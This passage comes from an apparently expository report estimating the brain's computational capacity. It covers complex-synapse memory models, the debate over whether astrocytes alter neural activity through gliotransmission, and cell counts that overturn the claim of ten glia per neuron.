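where Cₖ is the area of the beaker's base and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next one. Each beaker has twice the base area of the one before it, and each tube is half as wide as the last, so each variable is about four times slower than its neighbour.

An example with two beakers shows how this protects a memory. Suppose their base areas are 1 and 2, and long practice has filled both to a level of 4. A brief new lesson then empties the first beaker. In a synapse with only one variable, the lesson would erase the old weight. Here, liquid flows back from the second beaker until both stand at about 2.7, which restores most of the old weight. A new lesson would have to last longer to drain the second beaker too.

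With a full chain, the trace of a memory fades roughly as 1/√t. If it faded much more slowly, old changes would pile up and push the weight out of bounds. An earlier model by Fusi and colleagues, the cascade model, also passed memories from fast to slow processes, but the trace faded as 1/t. With N synapses, a memory that starts with a strength of √N falls to a strength of 1 after about √N new memories in the cascade model and about N in the newer one. For a million synapses, that is a thousand new memories compared with a million, although constant factors and a logarithm reduce the second figure. For the human brain's 10^14 synapses, Benna and Fusi put the potential gain at almost 10^7.

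This takes few variables, because each extra one makes the longest timescale four times longer. With 12 variables, the longest timescale is about 2^25, or 34 million, time steps. At one memory per minute, the rate Benna and Fusi use for illustration, that is 64 years. If each variable has 35 possible levels, the synapse has more than 10^18 possible states, but a computer simulating it has only 12 numbers to update. The slowest variable needs just two levels, so a switch like the one in the CaMKII example could serve as that variable.

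The model also reproduces some known features of learning. Synapses that have strengthened many times become harder to weaken, and spaced repetition works better than cramming. But the calculated memory lifetimes assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that the strength of every relevant synapse can be read. Performance also drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) describes the beaker model as even more abstract than the cascade model, which critics had already called too abstract. It defends the cascade model on the grounds that it fits an experiment on real synapses once a CaMKII switch is added.

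### What a complex synapse costs

Updating the chain takes about five operations per variable, two to find the flow through each tube and three to adjust each beaker. That makes 60 operations for 12 variables and 150 for 30, close to the baseline's upper allowance of 100 per spike. A program could use far fewer by updating each beaker a quarter as often as the one before it. The average would then stay below seven operations (5 + 5/4 + 5/16 and so on) however long the chain is, though each added variable would still need storage.

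Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested the model in artificial networks that learned two simple games in turn, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit. They replaced each adjustable number in the network with a chain of 30 variables. After learning to catch fruit, ordinary networks relearned pole balancing with great difficulty or not at all, while the networks with complex synapses relearned it quickly every time.

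The program had 30 times as many variables as the ordinary version but took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. This was partly because Kaplanis and colleagues updated the chains once for every 64 training examples, and partly because running time includes everything else the program does. Carlsmith roughly estimates that complex synapses need 2 to 30 times as much computation as simple ones.

When the networks had no store of past experiences to practise on, complex synapses helped with pole balancing but not with catching fruit, where the ordinary network learned slightly faster. In early tests on Atari video games, larger networks with complex synapses had difficulty matching ordinary ones, and Kaplanis and colleagues did not yet know why.

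Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate, and complex synapses are only one reason. Kording suggested to him that the brain might also adjust its ion channels as it learns. If it does, an estimate based on the number of synapses could be much too low, because neurons have far more channels than synapses.

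## Do astrocytes change neural activity in healthy animals?

Few biologists now doubt that astrocytes respond to neurons. The dispute is about whether astrocytes then change what neurons do. Every theory of astrocyte computing requires that they do, and most rely on gliotransmission, in which astrocytes release substances that affect neurons. Researchers can certainly make this happen, but Fiacco and McCarthy (2018), in *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur under Physiological Conditions*, call it "a pharmacological phenomenon rather than a physiological process", which happens when an experimenter applies a strong stimulus and not in ordinary life. In a companion article, *Gliotransmission*, Savtchouk and Volterra (2018) reply that the doubters have been looking at the wrong calcium signals.

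### Mice without the main calcium channel

An obvious experiment is to stop the calcium signals in astrocytes and see what changes. Many of these signals begin when the messenger IP3 opens a channel, the IP3 receptor, in the cell's calcium store. Of the receptor's three types, astrocytes seemed to have only type 2 (IP3R2), while neurons relied on the others. Deleting the IP3R2 gene therefore seemed likely to stop these signals in astrocytes without affecting neurons.

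Petravicz, Fiacco and McCarthy (2008), in *Loss of IP3 Receptor-Dependent Ca2+ Increases in Hippocampal Astrocytes*, tried this with slices of hippocampus from mice 10 to 16 days old. A mixture of three drugs that stimulate astrocytes raised calcium in 65% of 144 normal cells, but in none of 104 cells without IP3R2. Spontaneous signals appeared in 21% of the normal cells and were also absent in cells without IP3R2. A drug that makes the calcium stores leak worked equally well with or without the channel, so the stores still held calcium.

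The team found no sign that losing these signals affected the neurons. The small currents that neurons produce when they receive glutamate did not differ significantly in size, shape or frequency between 16 neurons from the altered mice and 15 from normal littermates. The background level of glutamate also seemed unchanged, producing a current of 35.7 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) in the altered mice and 33.7 in the normal ones.

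Agulhon and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal Short- and Long-Term Plasticity Are Not Modulated by Astrocyte Ca2+ Signaling*, then both reduced and raised astrocyte calcium in mice. One line of mice lacked the IP3R2 response. The other had an extra receptor in its astrocytes that let the team raise calcium there at will. Neither change affected signaling between neurons in the hippocampus or long-term potentiation (LTP), the lasting strengthening of synapses after intense activity.

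Henneberger and colleagues published the opposite result in the same year. Savtchouk and Volterra recount that when the team filled single astrocytes with a substance that holds calcium at a fixed level, LTP failed at nearby synapses in the same part of the hippocampus. Adding D-serine, which astrocytes may release, to the fluid around the slice fully restored LTP.

If gliotransmission matters to learning, mice without these calcium signals should behave differently. Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014), in *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways governing behavior*, deleted IP3R2 mainly in astrocytes, because other organs use it too. The deletion removed the channel from 82% of astrocytes in the hippocampus and 90% in the cortex. Drugs that raised calcium in 87% of normal astrocytes did so in only 3% after the deletion. The mice then took standard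 behavioral tests. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the deletion had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference real only if this value is below 0.05.

| Test | What it measures | Mice without IP3R2 / controls | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the open arms of a raised maze | Anxiety | 26 / 25 | 0.22 |
| Time hanging still when held by the tail | Depression-like behaviour | 14 / 15 | 0.39 |
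| Distance covered in an open box | Activity | 26 / 26 | 0.43 |
| Time on a rotating rod that speeds up | Coordination | 26 / 26 | 0.70 |
| Weaker startle after a warning sound | Filtering of sensations | 26 / 25 | 0.7 |
| Finding a hidden platform in a pool | Spatial learning | 46 / 53 | 0.92 |
| Finding the platform after it moves | Relearning | 46 / 53 | 0.97 |

These are respectable group sizes for mouse experiments, particularly in the pool. But the mice had lacked the channel since early in development, so other mechanisms might have made up for it. Petravicz and colleagues thought this unlikely across so many tests, though they expected more specific tests to turn up some effects. *Impairments in remote memory caused by the lack of type 2 IP3 receptors* (2019) later reported one such effect. Remote memory is memory long after learning. The mice in the pool had their first memory test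 two hours after the group had learned the task, so a deficit that develops slowly would not have shown up.

### Signals that survive the deletion

Savtchouk and Volterra's main objection is that deleting IP3R2 didn't silence astrocytes. The early experiments measured calcium in the cell body, which accounts for no more than 3% of the calcium activity in an adult astrocyte in a living mouse. Most of the activity consists of brief, local signals in the finest branches, the parts closest to synapses. Researchers who looked there with better instruments found that these signals largely survived without IP3R2.

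Petravicz and colleagues in McCarthy's group gave a partial answer to this in 2014. They argued that the surviving signals didn't seem to depend on neuronal activity. Even intense stimulation of the nerve fibres produced no detectable calcium response in astrocytes without IP3R2. A signal that doesn't depend on nearby neurons might still affect them, but it couldn't pass information from one neuron to another.

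This answer assumes that IP3R2 is the only IP3 receptor in astrocytes. Sherwood, Arizono and colleagues found in *Astrocytic IP3Rs* that the other two types also work there and produce small, local calcium events. Blocking all three types impaired LTP, although deleting IP3R2 alone had not. That fits Henneberger's result and suggests that the earlier deletion left some IP3-dependent calcium signaling intact.

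The result also depends on the kind of plasticity tested. In *Astrocytes Mediate In Vivo Cholinergic-Induced Synaptic Plasticity*, Navarrete and colleagues (2012) found that a form of LTP that depends on acetylcholine did change in mice without IP3R2. Agulhon and colleagues had used rapid electrical stimulation at the same set of synapses. Savtchouk and Volterra conclude that both results are right, and that the field had generalized from one channel and one form of LTP.

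They also object to the experiment that raised astrocyte calcium at will. The extra receptor kept calcium high for minutes across most of the cell, whereas natural signals are short and scattered. In an earlier experiment, astrocytes released their contents several times in response to repeated calcium pulses, but only once in response to one long rise. A steady signal may therefore not reproduce the effects of a natural one.

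Fiacco and McCarthy have a good reply to the claim that release requires a delicate calcium pattern in the right place. Many demonstrations of gliotransmission use crude stimuli, such as poking the cell, strongly changing its voltage or suddenly flooding it with calcium, and if those methods work, the claim is hard to maintain. Their criticism is stronger against experiments that force astrocytes to release something than against those that prevent release and find that something stops working. However, preventing release can also involve a harsh procedure, such as soaking up the cell's calcium, as Henneberger did.

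Astrocytes could also affect neurons without releasing any transmitter. *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* describes work by Wang and colleagues, who used drugs to rule out gliotransmission and found that astrocyte calcium still affected neurons by speeding up a pump that moves potassium into the astrocyte. This lowers the potassium around nearby neurons, which changes the currents at their synapses. The effect disappeared in mice without IP3R2. On this account, some effects that researchers had attributed to gliotransmission come from changes in how fast astrocytes take up potassium.

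Another proposal is that astrocytes do release gliotransmitters, but mostly in unhealthy tissue. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* suggests that calcium alone isn't enough to trigger release, and that astrocytes also need inflammatory molecules that may be too scarce in a healthy brain. Slicing a brain injures it, so experiments on slices might find release that rarely occurs in the intact animal.

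### A minority that releases glutamate

Differences among astrocytes may explain some of the disagreement. Surveys of gene activity had not detected the machinery for releasing glutamate in astrocytes, and doubters took this as evidence that astrocytes don't release it. Savtchouk and Volterra replied that even small amounts of a protein can matter. They cited an experiment on the cannabinoid receptor CB1, which is far more abundant in neurons than in astrocytes. Removing it from astrocytes, but not from neurons, altered synaptic plasticity and behaviour.

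de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, looked for a rare type of astrocyte instead of averaging over all of them. They combined eight sets of data on gene activity in single cells from the mouse hippocampus, and sorted the astrocytes into nine groups. In one group, the genes for releasing glutamate were active. These include the gene for VGLUT1, a protein that loads glutamate into the sacs from which cells release it. Data from the human hippocampus contained the same group.

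To see glutamate release directly, the team gave astrocytes in mouse brain slices a protein that glows when it detects glutamate. They used drugs to stop neurons from releasing glutamate, then stimulated the astrocytes through an artificial receptor. In a separate check, this stimulation raised calcium in every astrocyte tested, but in the glutamate experiment only 9 of 24 astrocytes released glutamate. They did so in less than a second, at hotspots on the cell. Stimulating a natural receptor gave a similar proportion, 6 of 18. After the team deleted VGLUT1 from astrocytes, only three cells responded, and more weakly. In the visual cortex of awake mice, acetylcholine or the artificial stimulus increased glutamate signals near 6 of 19 astrocytes.

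About a third of the cells responded each time, which helps explain why earlier experiments had disagreed. That fraction isn't an estimate for the whole brain, because the team chose a region of the hippocampus where they expected to find many of these cells, and they were more common in its upper part than its lower part.

Doubters could accept these results and still deny that the process happens naturally, because a puff of a drug is an artificial stimulus. The deletion of VGLUT1 is harder for them to explain, because it changed synapses and behaviour without one. In 16 slices from 12 mice, LTP was weaker around an astrocyte without VGLUT1 than around a normal one about 200 micrometres away. The p-value was 0.044, only just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

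The memory result is stronger. Ten mice without VGLUT1 in their astrocytes and two control groups totaling 21 mice received electric shocks in a chamber. All three groups learned to fear the chamber equally well. A day later, the mice without astrocyte VGLUT1 showed less fear there than either control group (p = 0.01 and p = 0.0007).

Mice with the same deletion had more seizures when given a seizure-inducing drug, so this release of glutamate seems to protect against seizures, even though glutamate usually excites neurons. De Ceglia and colleagues deleted a related protein, VGLUT2, from astrocytes in a part of the midbrain that controls movement. Dopamine neurons there then received more excitatory input, which suggests that glutamate from astrocytes normally restrains that input. A model of astrocytes would therefore need different rules for different circuits.

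The laboratories on each side have a stake in the answer. McCarthy co-authored the 2008 and 2014 deletion studies and the sceptical review, while Volterra co-authored both the reply and the glutamate study. Other groups have found evidence for each view. In 2014, Petravicz and colleagues counted about as many papers that found an effect in mice born without IP3R2 as papers that didn't.

### When effort fails

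The clearest evidence that astrocytes change behaviour comes from zebrafish. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* describes the experiment, which Mu and colleagues in Misha Ahrens's laboratory published in 2019. Zebrafish larvae swim against the current to stay in place. The team used virtual reality to make a larva perceive that it was slipping backwards however hard it swam. The larva swam harder at first, gave up after about 20 seconds, and tried again a little later.

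While the larva struggled, neurons that release noradrenaline fired and calcium built up in its astrocytes. The more attempts failed, the more calcium built up. When the team disabled the astrocytes with a laser, the larva didn't give up. When they activated the astrocytes artificially, it stopped swimming immediately.

The two manipulations together are much more convincing than either alone. Disabling the cells stops everything they do, including clearing away potassium and glutamate, so the endless swimming could in principle result from general damage, but that wouldn't explain why activating the same cells makes the larva stop.

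Three papers in Science in 2025 traced the chemical signals involved, each in a different animal. In zebrafish, Chen and colleagues found that astrocytes release ATP once enough calcium has built up, and the ATP turns into adenosine outside the cell. The adenosine excites neurons that inhibit swimming and suppresses neurons that drive it.

Thomas Papouin's team found that noradrenaline's effect on the strength of synapses in mice depended entirely on astrocytes. Most researchers had assumed that noradrenaline acts on neurons directly, but the effect remained when the team removed its receptors from the neurons.

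Kevin Guttenplan and colleagues in Marc Freeman's laboratory found that the fruit fly's equivalents of noradrenaline can also control whether astrocytes respond to other signals. Astrocytes in a dissected fly brain responded to none of the other neurotransmitters until the team added these equivalents, and then they responded to all of them. Freeman's laboratory had reported in 2016 that when a fly is suddenly turned upside down, the noradrenaline equivalents activate astrocytes, which then release a substance, probably adenosine, that quiets neurons.

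Much the same chain appeared in three very different animals, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. The results are also evidence against Fiacco and McCarthy's conclusion that only neurons have calcium-dependent release of transmitters. But they involve ATP, so they don't settle the older argument about glutamate and D-serine.

If noradrenaline acts on some synapses only through astrocytes, some of the effects that earlier researchers attributed to neuromodulation are produced by astrocytes. An estimate of the brain's computing power that adds separate allowances for neuromodulation and astrocytes would count those effects twice.

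It is less clear that mice give up in the same way as fish. One test in the table above measures something similar by recording how much of the time a mouse hung by its tail stays still instead of struggling. Noradrenaline raises calcium in astrocytes through IP3, so deleting IP3R2 should weaken the response. If astrocytes made mice give up, the mice with the deletion should have struggled for longer, but they hung still for 39.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the controls.

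The study used only 29 mice, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 15. That range includes a small version of the zebrafish effect, but probably not a large one. Mice may use other cells for this, or the deletion may have left the relevant signals intact. Cao and colleagues did find changes in a similar test, in which mice have to swim, but their mice lacked IP3R2 throughout the body, so the cause might lie outside the brain.

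### Memory, sleep and reward

Memory is harder to study because it involves no sudden change in behaviour. An engram is the group of neurons that become active when an animal learns something and again when it remembers it. One sign that a neuron has joined an engram is that it switches on a gene called c-Fos. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes experiments showing that learning also switches on c-Fos in some astrocytes, and that engram neurons lie within the territories of these astrocytes. Preventing c-Fos from switching on in astrocytes reduced both LTP and the memory of a frightening place. Activating the same astrocytes later made mice show fear in a place where nothing bad had happened.

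That last result suggests that these astrocytes can trigger a specific memory, but it doesn't show that they store it. An astrocyte whose territory contains engram neurons could make those neurons more active without holding any record of what they represent. A caption in The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (2026) says that a lack of tools has held back attempts to prove that astrocytes play a role in recall.

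Ryan Senne, Steve Ramirez and colleagues reported in September 2026 that astrocytes also become active in a reliable order. They fitted 14 mice with tiny head-mounted microscopes and recorded calcium in the same hippocampal astrocytes over several days (Hunterton, 2026, *Your brain's support cells keep their own time*). On the first day, the mice received four mild shocks in a chamber. After each shock, astrocytes reached their calcium peaks in an order that repeated from one shock to the next. Similar sequences appeared when the mice later returned to the chamber without being shocked, but not when they entered a new one.

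So the astrocytes' activity reflects which place the mouse is in and roughly how events unfolded there. But some neurons in the hippocampus, known as time cells, fire in similar sequences, and the astrocytes may simply have been responding to them. The team didn't block the astrocyte sequences to see whether memory suffered. The mice froze slightly less during a sequence, although freezing is the usual sign that a mouse remembers a shock. The microscope detected only the large, slow signals in cell bodies, which Savtchouk and Volterra regard as a small and unrepresentative part of astrocyte activity.

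Other recordings raise the same question. *Emerging roles of astrocytes* reports that researchers could work out a mouse's position more accurately from neurons and astrocytes together than from neurons alone. This is better evidence that astrocytes carry information of their own, but they might have been reflecting the activity of nearby neurons that the microscope didn't record. In another experiment, astrocyte calcium rose as a mouse approached a reward, but the review notes that this could have been a delayed response to running or to earlier neural activity.

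Sleep may involve a process similar to the one behind giving up, in which a signal slowly accumulates until it changes the state of the whole brain. Quanta Magazine reports that astrocytes appear to track how long an animal has been awake, probably through a build-up of calcium, and then release substances that promote sleep.

Astrocytes may also help animals learn from rewards. Julia Pai, a researcher in Ilya Monosov's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, has studied mice choosing between actions for rewards. Animals learn from these choices partly through a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. According to Biomedical Odyssey's *More Than Glue*, Pai's experiments and models suggest that astrocytes in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, make this signal less noisy. They might do so by balancing excitation and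 inhibition or by sharing signals between neurons. Pai says these possibilities still need explicit tests. Monosov also helped build the model in which a slow astrocyte network switches between hidden rules, so the two projects are not fully independent evidence that astrocytes guide choices.

### How fast astrocytes respond

These experiments also give some idea of which tasks astrocytes are quick enough to help with.

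| What the researchers timed | Animal | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Glutamate release after direct stimulation | Mouse | Less than a second |
| Calcium peaks after a foot shock | Mouse | Mostly a few seconds; tens of seconds for the full sequence |
| Giving up after useless effort | Zebrafish larva | About 20 seconds |

The first figure is measured from when a drug reaches the astrocyte, so it leaves out the time the cell would normally take to respond to neurons. It shows that an astrocyte's output can be quick, but not that the whole loop from neuron to astrocyte and back is. Savtchouk and Volterra claim only that the loop takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several minutes. They complain that critics often attack a stronger idea that was never part of the original proposal, namely that astrocytes respond to every synapse within milliseconds.

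The 20-second delay in the last row lets the larva gather evidence before giving up. If it stopped after one failed stroke, it would drift away in any brief surge of current. The delay doesn't indicate slow chemistry either, since the larva stopped at once when the researchers activated its astrocytes directly.

### What blocking an astrocyte can show

When an animal fails at a task after researchers block its astrocytes, the task must depend on those cells in some way. The astrocytes might process information. But they might equally support the neurons that do the processing, as a power supply supports a computer, by providing something the neurons need or keeping conditions right for them.

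Henneberger's LTP experiment shows how to distinguish some of these cases. Blocking calcium in one astrocyte stopped LTP nearby, but adding D-serine to the surrounding fluid restored it completely. The fluid delivered D-serine to every synapse alike, regardless of which ones had been active or when. LTP in that experiment therefore required D-serine to be present, but didn't require the astrocyte to compute where it should go. A simulation could replace this contribution with a constant, though that might not hold in a living animal, where the supply of D-serine may vary with alertness or the time of day.

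When astrocytes fail at housekeeping, the effects can also look like a failure of computing. Petravicz and colleagues discuss mice in which Tanaka and colleagues had weakened, but not abolished, the IP3 signal in astrocytes. The mice remembered the position of a hidden platform less precisely, though their LTP was normal. Their astrocytes had also pulled back from the synapses, along with the proteins that clear away glutamate, and Tanaka's team attributed the memory problem to this withdrawal.

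The VGLUT1 deletion is more specific than either of these, because it targets the loading of glutamate for release. But it can't show whether astrocytes release glutamate at precise times or at a steady rate, because losing either kind of release might weaken a memory. Researchers could test this by deleting VGLUT1 and then replacing the glutamate at a constant rate. If memory recovered, as LTP did with D-serine, the timing of release would not matter much.

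The best evidence that astrocytes compute comes from the zebrafish larvae, because the researchers could see what the astrocytes were tracking. Calcium rose with each failed attempt, and the larva stopped swimming when calcium was high enough. This is a calculation, since it adds up many past events and compares the total with a threshold. Neurons elsewhere might still keep the count, with the astrocytes only following it. A sharper test would raise calcium part of the way to the threshold before the larva starts to swim. If the astrocytes keep the count, the larva should stop early, and a larger rise in calcium should make it stop earlier.

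Such tests are difficult in most brains because researchers can't easily measure what an astrocyte sends out. They can measure a neuron's output directly by recording its spikes, and they can also record from the neurons that receive those spikes. Pai told Biomedical Odyssey that researchers have no equivalent measure for astrocytes, because astrocytes' effects probably occur at synapses around their finest branches. Researchers can tell from calcium that an astrocyte is active, but not what it has released or which synapses it has changed.

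## Do humans have more glia, or different glia?

Long before anyone could record astrocyte activity, many people argued that glia must be important because there were so many of them. Textbooks gave the human brain ten glia for every neuron, and some neuroscientists believed that the ratio rose with intelligence. In 1961 Robert Galambos proposed that neurons largely "execute the instructions glia give them". The ten-to-one ratio turned out to be badly wrong. The claim that human astrocytes are unusually large and elaborate is better supported, though the figure most often quoted for it is doubtful.

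### The ten-to-one myth

*The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting and found that the original data had always pointed to about one glial cell per neuron, with totals of 40 to 130 billion glia. A summary of the review, Neuroscientifically Challenged's *How many glial cells are there in the brain?*, traces much of the confusion to the biochemist Holger Hydén. Other scientists had written that there were "perhaps" ten times as many glia as neurons, but in the 1960s Hydén stated it as fact. He probably based this on the parts of the brainstem he studied, where glia do far outnumber neurons.

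Later writers applied the ratio to the whole brain and cited one another. The 1985 edition of *Principles of Neural Science*, the field's best-known textbook, gave 10 to 50 glia per neuron and about a trillion neurons, which would mean 10 to 50 trillion glia. A year later, a much more careful estimate of 40 to 50 billion glia attracted little attention.

Not everyone is sure that the claim began with Hydén. Yuhas and Jabr, in *Know Your Neurons*, looked for a study that supported the ratio and found none, and the neuroscientist Claus Hilgetag told them that the original source was impossible to find. Verkhratsky and Butt (2018), in *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Glial Numbers Legend*, admit that they repeated the claim in their 2007 textbook. The first calculation of the glia-to-neuron ratio, in 1936, gave 1.5.

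The claim should have looked suspicious anyway. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* that researchers had already counted the glia in the cortex and the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the brain, and found far too few. For the claim to be true, the rest of the brain, which weighs about 118 grams, would have had to contain nearly a trillion glia.

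### Counting nuclei

Azevedo and colleagues settled the matter with a method called the isotropic fractionator. Brain tissue is hard to sample fairly because its cells are packed very unevenly, so the method turns the tissue into a liquid. The team hardened each brain with a fixative, dissected it into regions, and ground these up in a detergent that dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly, so a few small samples are enough to estimate their total number. Since a brain cell has one nucleus, this is also the number of cells.

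A blue fluorescent dye marks the DNA in every nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the total number of cells. An antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of glia, shows what fraction are neurons. In the cerebellum, for example, about 81% of the 85.1 billion nuclei carried NeuN, which makes 69 billion neurons.

The team counted four brains, from men aged 50 to 71, and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells.

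| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons (billions) | Other cells (billions) | Other cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 82% | 16.3 | 60.8 | 3.76 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.23 |
| Everything else | 8% | 0.7 | 7.7 | 11.35 |
| Whole brain | 100% | 86.1 | 84.6 | 0.99 |

("Everything else" leaves out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies cut it at inconsistent places.)

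Some critics worried that the grinding destroyed nuclei, but later comparisons with traditional counts supported the method. NeuN also misses a few kinds of neuron, but these are too rare to change the totals much. The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. None of these uncertainties supports the old estimate of ten glia per neuron.

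The late Ben Barres, a leading glia researcher at Stanford University, gave a much higher figure, telling Yuhas and Jabr that glia make up at least 80% of the brain's cells. He argued that the brain makes most of its neurons early in pregnancy, while the amount of DNA in the forebrain grows about eightfold between the 20th week and the age of two, so most of the cells added in that period should be glia. But the forebrain doesn't include the cerebellum, which has 80% of the brain's neurons. In Azevedo and colleagues' counts, about 80% of the cells outside the cerebellum are also non-neuronal, so Barres's calculation was probably about right for the forebrain.

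The non-neuronal cells include the cells of blood vessels, so 84.6 billion is an upper limit on glia. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) identified 13,473 cells one by one in intact slices from three people, and 36% of the non-neuronal cells belonged to blood vessels. This suggests that vessels contribute more cells than is assumed in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a comparison of pigs and their relatives with other mammals, which assumes they contribute few because they fill less than 3% of the cortex. If the 36% share is similar elsewhere, the whole brain has about 54 billion glia, not far from the 60 billion that Verkhratsky and Butt give.

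### Why the ratio varies so much

The ratio of glia to neurons differs between brain regions mainly because neuron density differs. Dividing Azevedo and colleagues' counts by the weight of each region gives 49 million non-neuronal cells per gram in the cortex and its white matter, 104 million in the cerebellum and 66 million in the rest of the brain. That density varies about twofold, while the number of neurons per gram varies almost eightyfold, from 6 million to 448 million, because the cerebellum is full of tiny neurons.

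Azevedo and colleagues suggest that this happens because neurons form first as the brain grows, and glia then multiply among them until they fill the available space. A given volume ends up with a similar number of glia whether it holds a few large neurons or many small ones.

White matter has far more non-neuronal cells per neuron than grey matter because the cell bodies of its axons are mostly elsewhere and it contains many oligodendrocytes, the glia that wrap axons in insulation. In one hemisphere, the cortex's white matter had 19.9 billion non-neuronal cells and 1.3 billion neurons, or about 15 non-neuronal cells per neuron. The cortex's grey matter had 1.48 per neuron.

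The glia-to-neuron ratio varies widely even within grey matter. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues found 1.5 glia per neuron in the temporal cortex as a whole, but 0.5 in its second layer and 4.9 in its outermost layer, which has few neurons.

### How many glia are astrocytes?

Most theories of glial computing are about astrocytes, which are a minority of glia. Verkhratsky and Butt put astrocytes at 20–40% of glia, oligodendrocytes at 40–60%, and microglia, the brain's immune cells, at about 10%. For the human neocortex, BioNumbers' *Distribution of neuroglia cells in neocortex of adult female* gives astrocyte shares near or below the bottom of that range, 17.3% for women and 20.2% for men. However, astrocytes made up 40% of the glia in the visual cortex of young monkeys and 57% in the upper cortical layers of adult monkeys.

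Part of the difficulty is telling the cells apart. *Distinction of Neurons, Glia and Endothelial Cells in the Cerebral Cortex* reports that a common way of recognising neurons in stained tissue can fail for small ones. *Hierarchical deconvolution for extensive cell type resolution in the human brain* estimates the mix of cell types from chemical tags on their DNA instead of by looking at the cells. It puts astrocytes at only 14% of glia in the cortex. But its figure for the cerebellum, 1.89 glia per neuron, is about eight times the ratio found by counting nuclei, so its percentages should be treated with some caution.

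With 60 billion glia, a share of 14–40% means 8 to 24 billion astrocytes, or one for every 4 to 10 neurons. The cerebellum lowers this ratio because it has so many neurons. For the neocortex alone, *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives 4.8 billion astrocytes in women and 7.8 billion in men. *Significant loss of neurons is a normal part of ageing* (Jarrett, 2017) reports combined estimates of 19.8 and 23.7 billion cortical neurons. That makes one astrocyte for every three or four neurons.

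### Does the ratio go with intelligence?

Verkhratsky and Butt collected ratios from across the animal kingdom. Those for mammals are for the cortex.

| Animal | Glia per neuron |
|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.1 |
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm) | 0.2 |
| Rodents | 0.3–0.4 |
| Rhesus monkey | 0.5–1.0 |
| Cat | 1.1 |
| Horse | 1.2 |
| Great ramshorn snail (ganglia in the mouth region) | 1.3 |
| Human | 1.5 |
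| Göttingen minipig | 2.2 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.4 |
| Elephants and fin whale | 4–8 |

The glia figures in the table do not track intelligence across species. They rise steadily from flies to mice, monkeys and people, but the snail's figure is nearly as high as the human one, and the minipig's is higher.

Neuron size explains the pattern better. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* compares a 68-gram pig brain with a 62-gram bonnet monkey brain. They have almost the same number of non-neuronal cells, 4.6 and 4.9 billion, but the pig has 2.2 billion neurons and the monkey 3.8 billion. The pig has a higher ratio of non-neuronal cells to neurons because it has fewer neurons.

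The whale figures may change. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, note that counts in brain slices suggest whales have more cortical neurons than humans, while predictions based on dissolved brains of related animals suggest they have no more than a few billion. If the lower figure is right and the glia counts stand, the ratio of glia to neurons in whales is even higher.

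Humans also don't have more glia than expected for a primate with a brain of that weight. Based on the pattern in six other primate species, Azevedo and colleagues expected a brain of human weight to have 113 billion non-neuronal cells. They found 25% fewer, which is within the range of deviations they had seen in the other species.

### Larger astrocytes

So the case for human glia has to rest on what the cells are like. Most of it comes from two papers by Oberheim and colleagues, from 2006 and 2009. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reports that they measured the territory of a human grey-matter astrocyte at 142.6 micrometres across, compared with 56 in mice, which makes its volume 16.5 times as large. *Human and mouse cortical astrocytes* (Degl’Innocenti and Dell’Anno, 2023) adds that the human cells had about ten times as many main branches, 37.5 compared with 3.75.

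Oberheim and colleagues also described a type of astrocyte with long, beaded branches that they found only in humans and other apes. This part of the case has weakened because, according to *On astrocyte-neuron interactions*, these cells may be ordinary astrocytes reacting reversibly to injury or disease, and other species have them too. Injury and disease are a concern with human tissue because surgeons rarely remove healthy brain. According to the same review, monkey astrocytes are larger than those of mice but, when analysed carefully, not much more complex. *Special characteristics of human astrocytes and their roles in brain homeostasis* (Kousa, Talvio and colleagues, 2026) still holds that human astrocytes are distinctive, in the genes they use as well as in shape, and that primates have astrocyte populations of their own.

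### Two million synapses?

The most quoted estimate is that one human astrocyte covers 270,000 to 2 million synapses. *Perisynaptic Astrocytic Processes as Communication Hubs and Early Sites of Dysfunction*, a 2026 review, repeats the upper value and gives 20,000 to 120,000 for rodents. The human range looks like an extrapolation from volume rather than a count, since multiplying the rodent figures by 16.5 gives 330,000 to 2 million.

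The upper value is hard to reconcile with other counts. If each of the 4.8 billion astrocytes in a woman's neocortex covered 2 million different synapses, the neocortex would have about 10^16 synapses. That is ten times the highest figure Carlsmith uses for the whole brain.

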